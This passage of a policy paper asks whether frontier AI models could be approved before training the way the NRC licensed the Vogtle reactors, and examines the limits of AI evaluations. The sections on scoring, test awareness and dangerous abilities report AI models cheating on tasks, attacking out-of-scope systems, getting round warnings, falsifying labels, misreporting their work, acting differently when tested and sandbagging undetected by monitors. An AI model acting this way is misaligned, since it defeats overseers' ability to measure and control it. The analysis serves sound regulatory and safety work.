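| Combined licence | Before construction; changes need the NRC's approval | The designer and the company propose them, and the NRC approves them | The company; the NRC reviews the results and inspects a sample of the work | Construction, then loading fuel |
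| Salvador | During training or soon after | Mainly the regulator, with the developer | The developer; the regulator repeats a sample | Training, then deployment |
| Belfield | Left open; the developer submits plans for evaluations before training | Safety institutes and standards bodies develop the tests | The developer, and later independent bodies | Training, then the release of potentially dangerous models |
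| Mark and Scher | Left open; the developer makes a case for release before development | An agency with powers from Congress | The developer | Training, publication of weights, and access for other companies |
| OpenAI | Left open; the company expects its guidelines to change | The company | The company | Further reinforcement learning, then use by employees, then release |

All of these proposals include some approval before or during training and some check before release. Unlike a combined licence, none of them commits the regulator at the first approval to the results it will accept for the second. In Salvador's scheme, the agency makes a similar commitment when it agrees to the final certification basis, but by then training is finished or nearly finished.

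### Four premises

The case for approving frontier models on the pattern of the combined licence depends on four premises:

1. **A regulator can write the acceptance criteria before training.** The NRC could do this for Vogtle because it had a nearly complete design. A training plan may say much less about the model that will result.
2. **Passing the tests gives reasonable assurance that the model is safe enough for its proposed use.** At Vogtle, the tests showed that the plant matched a safety analysis that the NRC had already accepted. Tests of an AI model might have to support the whole case for safety themselves.
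3. **The dangerous step comes after the tests.** A reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident, so the NRC could wait until the plant was complete. An AI model may be able to cause harm during training or when only the developer's staff are using it.
4. **Someone independent of the developer can verify the results and refuse permission.** The NRC had its own inspectors and the legal power to keep the plant idle. An AI regulator would need comparable access, expertise and authority.

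If all four premises are true, a regulator could approve a training run and promise that the developer may deploy the model if it meets criteria set in advance. The premise that criteria can be written in advance matters least to safety. If only that one is false, a regulator could still protect the public by setting the criteria later, as Salvador proposes, and the main loss would be the developer's early assurance that it may deploy. If any of the others is false, a model could meet every criterion, or appear to, and still do serious harm.

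## Whether tests for a model can be fixed before it is trained

A regulator can always set a number before training starts, but it is harder to choose one that will still measure what the regulator intended once the model is finished, without changes to the test. At Vogtle, a tank bottom 3.4 feet above a nozzle meant the same thing in 2022 as it had in 2012, because the figure came from a finished design and the physics behind it did not change during construction.

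A training plan fixes the data, the amount of computation, the architecture and the training method, but it does not describe what the model will do. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate particular abilities, but Salvador concedes in *Certified Safe* that these estimates will not necessarily reveal abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Some gains also come from outside the plan. When researchers discovered that models do better when prompted to reason step by step, every sufficiently capable model improved at once, with no further training.

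### Four kinds of criteria

Criteria for an AI model can cover the security of its weights, the safeguards around it, its behaviour or its capabilities. A criterion is closer to a design commitment at a reactor when the developer designs more of what it covers.

Security of the weights comes closest to what a reactor's acceptance tests cover. People design the locks, networks and staff permissions that protect a model from theft, so the regulator can check the finished arrangements against the plans before training begins. *Certified Safe* suggests rating each data centre by the attackers it could withstand, up to a state's own hackers, and allowing it to train models only up to a matching level of capability. However, a model may turn out more capable than the developer predicted, and so need a more secure site than the one it is in.

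Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. They include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers, and checks on who is using the system. A developer can commit to these before training, much as a reactor company commits to a valve. But how well they work depends partly on the finished model, because a more capable one may give dangerous help in reply to requests that look harmless. It also depends on attackers, who keep inventing new methods.

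Behaviour is what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it keeps to its task. A developer can state the intended behaviour in advance and train the model towards it, which is a kind of commitment. But no known training method guarantees that a model will always keep to its task, whereas a builder who follows the drawings will get a tank at the right height.

Limits on capability are the furthest from a design commitment. Developers don't design a model's ability to break into computers; it largely comes with general programming skill, which they want. The regulator could instead make the criterion conditional, so that a model with a certain ability may be deployed only with certain safeguards. The capability test would then determine which other criteria apply. The Vogtle entry on pipe breaks has a similar either-or structure.

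### An illustrative table

The following table is an illustration that uses an imaginary model and invented numbers. No regulator has proposed these entries. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

| Subject | Commitment | Inspection or test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Nobody can copy the weights without the approval of two authorised employees. | Inspect the access controls at each data centre. An outside team spends 30 days trying to copy a dummy file of the same size. | The team fails to copy the file, and a report concludes that every route to the weights requires two approvals. |
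| Safeguards | The public version gives no useful help with making a biological weapon. | Twenty specialists each spend 40 hours trying to get answers to 50 restricted questions. | No specialist gets a complete answer to more than one question. |
| Behaviour | As an agent, the model acts only within the scope that its user assigns. | Carry out 3,000 agent runs on varied tasks. | No action outside the assigned scope in 3,000 agent runs. |
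| Capability | Without human help, the model cannot take over a well-defended company network. | Run the model ten times against each of 40 simulated networks, after removing its tendency to refuse. | The model takes over no network in any run. |

For each row, the regulator also has to settle the set of tasks, the tools available, the scoring rule and the amount of elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

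Before a model is trained, the regulator can settle nearly all the details of a test of whether its weights can be stolen. An outside team tries the possible routes for stealing the file. The regulator has to decide whether the team may trick employees or enter the building, and how much money it may spend. Scoring is easy because the team either gets the file or does not.

The regulator can write the 50 safeguard questions early and keep them secret, but the specialists should use the attacks known at the time of the test. *Certified Safe* recommends using the elicitation methods that people will have in the planned deployment. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the specialists should be able to as well. An expert has to decide what counts as a complete answer, the same sort of judgement as whether insulation at Vogtle was a "suitable equivalent".

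For **behaviour**, the number of runs is easy to fix in advance. Their length is harder to fix, because a run could last ten minutes or a week and models are improving quickly. The length of task that frontier models can complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, tasks chosen a year before the final test would be an eighth as long as those the finished model could handle. The tools matter because an agent without internet access has few ways to leave its scope. Elicitation here means providing realistic temptations, such as a password that would let the agent finish sooner. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A developer might therefore pass by giving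 its test agents more careful instructions than customers will write.

The scoring rule for behaviour has to cover attempts that a security barrier blocked and trivial lapses such as opening a file in the wrong folder. A person or, more likely, another AI model also has to read the records of 3,000 runs. If the criterion is zero failures and the grader wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, a perfectly behaved model would fail about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). People would therefore have to review the flagged runs, and their rulings would decide the result.

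For **capability**, the regulator has to choose test networks that will still resemble real ones when training ends. Tools can make a large difference. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the only system with a web search tool solved 14 problems that no other system had solved on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Elicitation also needs a limit, such as the $300 a problem that *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) allows every model. That limit is fair for comparing models, but a determined attacker could spend more, and $300 will probably buy more computation by the time a new model is ready.

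Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the hardest FrontierMath problems, gives an idea of how detailed a test's instructions have to be. A model may use up to a million tokens, which are short pieces of text, and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Each program it runs may take up to 30 seconds, and the instructions list eight software libraries by version number. A simulated attack on a company would need more detailed instructions than these problems, which each have a single answer that a computer can check.

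Even four well-specified rows might leave out the most important hazard. Salvador thinks drawing up a complete list of requirements is perhaps the most threatening problem for approving AI before release. He warns of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that future harms will be no worse than past ones. A complete list is even harder to draw up before training, because nobody can write a row for an ability that first appears halfway through the run.

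### Tests that go out of date

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, some of which could take experts weeks. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would be three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

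In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

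The rise from about 5% to 97.6% took 14 months. The corrections make the two figures not quite comparable, but they account for at most a small part of the difference. Progress at a single company could be even faster. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, still scored below 10% in early 2026.

Suppose that in July 2025 a regulator had approved a training run on condition that the finished model scored no more than 20% on Tier 4, as a rough limit on its ability to do research. The limit would have looked generous, because it was about three or four times the best score at the time. A year later, every leading model would have exceeded it, and the regulator would have had to refuse them all or abandon the limit. Salvador wrote in 2024 that nearly all AI benchmarks become saturated within a few years, and Tier 4 took little more than one.

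However, a safety limit does not have to remain useful for ranking models. If the test really measured something dangerous, a jump from 5% to 98% would be the warning it was meant to give. A limit on taking over company networks makes sense for as long as such takeovers do harm. The narrower lesson of FrontierMath is that the regulator should state the limit in terms of the harm and be wary of using a convenient benchmark instead.

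That advice is difficult to follow because harm is harder to measure than mathematical ability. American rules for rocket launches cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001. Salvador thinks it unreasonable to expect such precision for AI, since there is too little experience of the harms. More realistic tests also tend to need more judgement. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the results and found none useful. That is informative, but whether a model met a criterion based on this task would depend on who did the scoring.

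### Results that depend on the scoring rule

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

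The table gives METR's estimates under three ways of scoring the cheating. The last column applies a hypothetical criterion that the time horizon must be below 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
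| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – | Fail |

METR had already fixed its scoring rule in advance. Its standard method counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours, but METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The rule works well enough when cheating is rare. When cheating is common, the rule lowers the estimate for a model that might have been able to do the tasks honestly. If approval required a model to score below a capability limit, a model could then pass because it cheated.

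The criterion would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. Even with cheating counted as failure, the interval extends to 40 hours, so the model would fail a 24-hour limit applied to the top of the interval. A shortage of hard tasks can also widen the interval. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little indication of where its ability ended.

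METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but it was an expert opinion, not a check against a criterion. Better tasks may help, although METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

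### Tests with errors in them

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most carefully prepared AI tests, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model has to fix a fault or add a feature, and automatic tests then check its work. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 older problems, three engineers to each, and filtering out the defective ones.

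That did not remove all the flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that the problem did not specify.

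The opposite problem was leakage, because the tasks and their solutions were public. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them contained a required detail from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The more cautious of OpenAI's two reviews counted 200 broken tasks, leaving 531 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 must have been on broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been correct solutions,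 but some tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

When a criterion is fixed early, the timing of these discoveries matters more than the number of errors. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified became obvious once models had solved most of the problems that weren't flawed and progress slowed. OpenAI also used AI models to find the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, and says that they make such checks much easier. A regulator who fixes a difficult test before training may therefore be unable to find its errors until a model is good enough to expose them.

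A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. This is unfair to the developer if the criterion is a minimum score, but if the criterion is a limit on a dangerous capability, a model that ought to fail may pass.

Publishing a test in advance can undermine it for AI in a way that it does not for reactors. Publishing the required height of a tank does not affect what a surveyor will measure, but developers can train on a published AI test, deliberately or by accident. If the regulator keeps the questions secret, neither the developer nor opponents at a public hearing can check whether they are any good. The FrontierMath benchmark uses a compromise in which OpenAI, which funded it, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI withheld the rest. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could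 not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results give no sign that access helped.

### Fixing how the tests will be chosen

The regulator could fix a procedure for choosing the tests instead of the tests themselves. The NRC did something similar with design acceptance criteria, which govern how designers complete an unfinished part of a reactor. Before training, the approval would specify who will write the tasks, how independent experts will check them, how much testers may spend, and who will settle doubtful scores. The tasks would be written shortly before the model was finished, so they could not leak into most of its training.

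The procedure could include a minimum rate at which a test must detect models that break a requirement, and the regulator could set that rate before training. For the behaviour row, a developer could train several copies of an older model to occasionally act outside their assigned scope, and the new test would have to detect, say, 95% of them. Meeting this standard would show that the test works on older models, though violations by a more capable model might be harder to detect.

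*FrontierMath Erdős* shows how well a test fixed before training can work in a favourable field. Bloom chose 68 problems from 652 that mathematicians had not yet solved, and models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The test needs no answer key, which could contain errors, and solutions could not have leaked because none existed. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only two problems (3%), so the test can still measure a lot of improvement. Dangerous abilities are harder to test this way, since no program can check whether a plan for a biological weapon would work.

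*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for starting with less detail. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than general principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends relying mainly on principles at first, with close supervision, and probably moving towards rules as regulators learn. It also recognises that some requirements can be specific from the start, which fits the contrast between the weights row and the capability row.

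The recommendation assumes that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. If they can, they have less need for certainty, which is the main benefit a combined licence gives a reactor company. If they cannot, procedural criteria will only partly satisfy them, because they will know how the regulator intends to choose the tests but not how hard the tests will be.

### Limits relative to an existing model

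Another option is to require that the new model be no more dangerous than one already in use. METR used similar reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, and it judged the newer model to be one of these. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and found no risky changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. A training plan would describe much of the information about such changes, so a regulator could check part of the comparison before training.

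Relative limits also make some faults in a test less important. If both models take the same test under the same conditions, a wrong answer key affects both, and the regulator can replace outdated tasks without choosing a new number. A relative limit does not help when the fault affects the two models differently, for example if one cheats far more than the other.

If each model were allowed to be 20% more capable than the last on some measure, the tenth would be about six times as capable as the starting point (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The regulator can prevent this compounding by comparing every new model with the same earlier one. But developers usually pay for a frontier training run to get a model much more capable than existing ones, so a relative limit on capability suits minor updates. For a new generation, a relative limit is more useful in the behaviour row, where the developer could reasonably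 promise that the new model will leave its scope no more often than the old one.

### Amendments and a second approval

The regulator could also fix the tests early and amend them when they prove faulty. Southern Nuclear relied on such an amendment at Vogtle, where the entry that required nitrogen for a test was as faulty as a programming task that doesn't give the function name a solution must use. One difficulty is that a training run could end before a review as slow as the NRC's was finished.

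The choice of which test problems to review for flaws can bias the score. OpenAI looked for flaws in SWE-bench Verified among the problems that its model had failed to solve. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good answers, but the resulting corrections can only raise the score. If a model had to score below a limit on capability, the developer would have a reason to look for flaws among the problems the model had solved. A fair procedure would review a random sample of solved and unsolved problems, and the reviewers would not know how a correction would affect the result. The regulator could also make the start of the final tests the deadline for requesting amendments, except for faults that those tests reveal.

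If criteria set early need this much revision, it may be simpler to approve the training run first and write the release criteria later, as Salvador proposes and as regulators do for reactors under Part 50. The developer would lose its early assurance, but this probably matters less to an AI company than to a reactor company. A reactor has almost no other use if it isn't allowed to operate, whereas a developer whose model fails can fine-tune it again or offer it for a narrower purpose, and can use the same data centre for its next model. The loss would matter more if training runs cost hundreds of billions of dollars, as Belfield thinks possible.

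The two approaches can also be combined. The first approval could settle all the security criteria, the safeguards the model must have, and the limit in the behaviour row. The second could settle the tasks for testing behaviour and everything to do with capability. The developer would then know a useful part of the list before spending most of its money.

### When flexibility leaves nothing fixed

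Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, but together they could make a criterion meaningless. Suppose a regulator approves a training run on condition that the model keeps to its assigned scope "in suitable tests". The developer helps to choose the tests, and the model leaves its scope in 40 of 3,000 test runs. The developer persuades the regulator that 25 of these lapses were harmless and should not count. It attributes ten more to badly worded tasks, which the regulator removes. For the remaining five, it points out that an existing model does no better, and the regulator accepts that comparison instead of the original limit. It is then hard to think of a result that would have led to a refusal.

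Before training, a regulator should be able to describe a test result that would keep the model out of use, whatever the developer later argued about the test. In the behaviour row, this could be a confirmed case of an agent breaking into an outside company's computers. The approval can make that result disqualifying without specifying the test tasks in advance. It also has to name who may change the criteria, and that cannot be the developer. If nobody can describe a disqualifying result for a row, the regulator has only promised to decide later, and it would be more honest to call the arrangement a two-step approval.

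The approval also needs a rule for tests that turn out not to work. At Vogtle, a faulty entry remained in force until the NRC amended it, so the company could not load fuel in the meantime. The same rule would have delayed GPT-5.6 Sol if its approval had depended on a robust measurement of its time horizon. That delay might well have been unnecessary, because METR had other grounds for thinking that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But if a model could go ahead whenever its test did not work, developers would have little reason to help find and fix faulty tests before training ended.

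## Whether passing the tests would show that a model is safe enough

Suppose a regulator sets sound tests before training and the finished model meets every criterion. The regulator would still have to judge, from a few thousand trials under chosen conditions, how safe the model would be over years of use by millions of people.

At Vogtle, the safety analysis let the NRC use measurements made in a plant without fuel, such as those of the heat exchanger, to draw conclusions about accidents that nobody had staged.

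### The missing safety analysis

Nothing available for a frontier model serves the same purpose. Scaling laws are the closest thing the field has to physics, but they are used to estimate how well a model will predict text, not what it will do when a login page blocks its task. A written account of the intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is closer to a design. OpenAI trains its models on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI hopes the resulting judgement will carry over to new situations, but nobody can calculate from the Model Spec how far it will, so the company has to test for that as well.

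Researchers can also examine a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of its Mythos 5.2 model, in which an investigator with tools for reading these states reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored how strongly a given state, such as treating the situation as a test, had influenced what the model did. The audit gives useful evidence about the runs reviewed, but it does not predict what the model will do in future runs.

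A simpler argument, which came close to a safety analysis, was possible for weaker models. If a model cannot break into a protected network, it will not do so by mistake or at a criminal's request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking in November 2024. Two years later, the argument is hard to make for the leading models. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

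Without an accepted analysis, the argument for safety has to rest entirely on the tests. In principle, testing could be enough for a model if there were enough runs and they closely resembled real use. Drug regulators rely heavily on trials, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the later trials use patients who have the disease.

### What 3,000 runs without a failure would show

Take the illustrative criterion that an agent must complete 3,000 runs without once acting outside its assigned scope. If the model fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a pass, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

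(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. If customers start a million runs a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

Rates of this size are realistic. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, and had the new model redo the last step of each in a simulation. An AI monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Such behaviour includes deleting stored data without asking and disabling a monitoring system. The rate was 0.063%, less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the simulation does not directly measure safety outside the company. A model that failed at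 this rate would have about a 15% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure.

More runs without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate roughly in proportion. To show that a million daily runs would produce no more than one failure a day, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, three million runs would cost about $500 million. Most tests are cheaper, but the long, realistic ones from which a regulator would learn most are expensive.

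The harm from 1,000 failures a day depends on what the failures are. An agent that opens the wrong folder does little damage, so a developer could tolerate many failures of that kind. The tolerable rate for an agent breaking into a hospital's computers is probably far lower than testing alone could demonstrate. A reactor's emergency cooling system might also fail once in a thousand demands, but it faces very few demands in the life of the plant.

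The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent and representative. If the 3,000 runs were 50 repetitions of each of 60 tasks, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, the effective sample size would be 60. The upper bound would then be about 5% of tasks instead of 0.1% of runs.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results depend on the choice of tasks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI also gave the models hard security problems, but in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. Astra completed an attack on software outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according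 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Both tests measured whether a model stays within its scope, and both ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, yet they ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. A regulator that had chosen OpenAI's test as its criterion would have recorded a perfect score of zero for Astra. OpenAI writes that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services.

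### Failing and trying again

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test by luck. If the developer can test it ten times, with fresh runs each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A developer could save ten similar versions of a model late in training, test them all privately and submit one that passed, and the regulator might never know about the failed tests.

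Developers are more likely to retrain a model that has failed than to resubmit it unchanged, which makes a later pass harder to interpret. If a reactor pump fails its test, engineers can replace the damaged part and run the test again. The second result is about as informative as the first, because a pump cannot pass a flow test without delivering the flow. A developer, however, can use the failed runs as training examples until the model does well on runs of that kind. This may remove the tendency that caused the failures, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test, and repeating the test would not show which had happened.

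OpenAI took some care over this with Astra. It did not build training environments to match the test with the forbidden target, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also wrote two tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a second AI model had just blocked an action as unsafe, and Astra never tried to get round the decision. In the other, Astra tried to get round warnings, such as a refusal of access, in 19% of runs, against 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results, including the 19%, are better evidence than a pass on a repeated test would be. But a new test has this advantage only until the developer trains the model on its results.

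Improvement on one kind of test can also hide a lack of improvement elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and tentative study, found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in almost none of the environments in an unfinished benchmark. On closer inspection, the model had sometimes given a false account of what its solution did, and it also exploited flaws in a separate programming task. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as often as an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5.5.

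### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, which delivers the same flow whether or not an inspector is watching, a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models and people largely agreed on which scenarios looked authentic. The signs of a test included technical terms from evaluations, a tool for submitting an answer and an unusually formal exchange.

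OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at recognising when it is being tested, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). Even in a simulation based on real conversations, inconsistent replies from the simulated tools can reveal the test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. At one high setting of reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. On one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial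 evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because of the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

Recognising a test can change what a model does, but does not always. In one environment where Fable 5.2 took shortcuts, peralice added a line at the start of the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If the result for Fable 5.2 holds up, an openly announced test could understate that model's rate of shortcuts by a factor of about five.

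Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in the test about warnings with comparable moments in real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

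Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but models that were told the test's true purpose did much better, and those that were told a false one did much worse. The same pattern appeared when models guessed the purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick that they were supposed to ignore. The sample of six models was small, and the study matched tests with real cases only approximately.

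Evaluation awareness therefore does not always make a model look safer than it is. But a regulator would find this bias much harder to correct than one of known size and direction, because it varies with the model and with the model's guess about the test. Developers' reports do not yet help much. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed.

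Testers can try to make tests more like real use. OpenAI made a serious attempt by simulating Codex tasks. An AI judge comparing simulated tasks with the originals mistook the simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. The figure for the original records, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%. When OpenAI left out every task in which Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this kind of work.

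However, OpenAI can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and it found that Astra can control its written reasoning much better than earlier models could. Testers may also struggle to hide who they are. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name, despite some countermeasures, and inferred the identity of a human operator.

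### Low scores on dangerous abilities

Most of the acceptance criteria at Vogtle required equipment to do something, such as transfer heat or open a valve. A capability limit instead requires a model to fail at a task, and the model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers have not found how to bring it out.

AISI stresses that its Zero Energy results show the minimum that the models can do. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results, according to Help Net Security. AISI has also found that raising the usual limits on computation changes a model's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but it might have succeeded with ten times the budget.

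Other features of the test made success easier. No human defenders were watching the network, some of its Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The break-ins therefore don't prove that Astra could take over a well-defended company. A regulator that set a limit on this ability would have to decide how to allow for the chance that a test overstates it or understates it.

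A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model seemed able to do so without the company's monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it makes a low score somewhat weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Refusals can also make a clean result less informative, because a refused task does not show how the model would have behaved if it had done the work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases, but two of the models frequently refused the tasks.

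### The configuration that the approval covers

AISI obtained its figure of 29.2% with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, so the figure does not show how often the public version would complete one. It indicates what could happen if the safeguards failed or somebody ran the model without them. Likewise, a clean result with the classifiers on would not support approving a version with fewer restrictions for selected customers.

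Test results also depend on the model's instructions. In results that AISI provided for OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI explicitly ruled out internet access. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later in September, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of runs. The model often asked for permission before acting, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. A user who answered "no" might have stopped it, so the way a test environment answers the model's questions also affects the results.

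In another set of OpenAI's tests, agents worked in realistic office software, and testers counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a standing instruction listing the actions that need the user's approval. The instruction reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. If passing required a rate below 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass only with the instruction.

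An approval would therefore have to specify the whole configuration: the weights, the safeguards, the standing instructions, the tools, and the limits on reasoning effort and run length. The regulator would then need an inspection like the one at Vogtle, which confirmed that the installed squib valves matched the tested ones. It is easy to check that two files of weights are identical, but harder to check the rest, because a developer can change a classifier or an instruction in an afternoon and customers connect their own tools.

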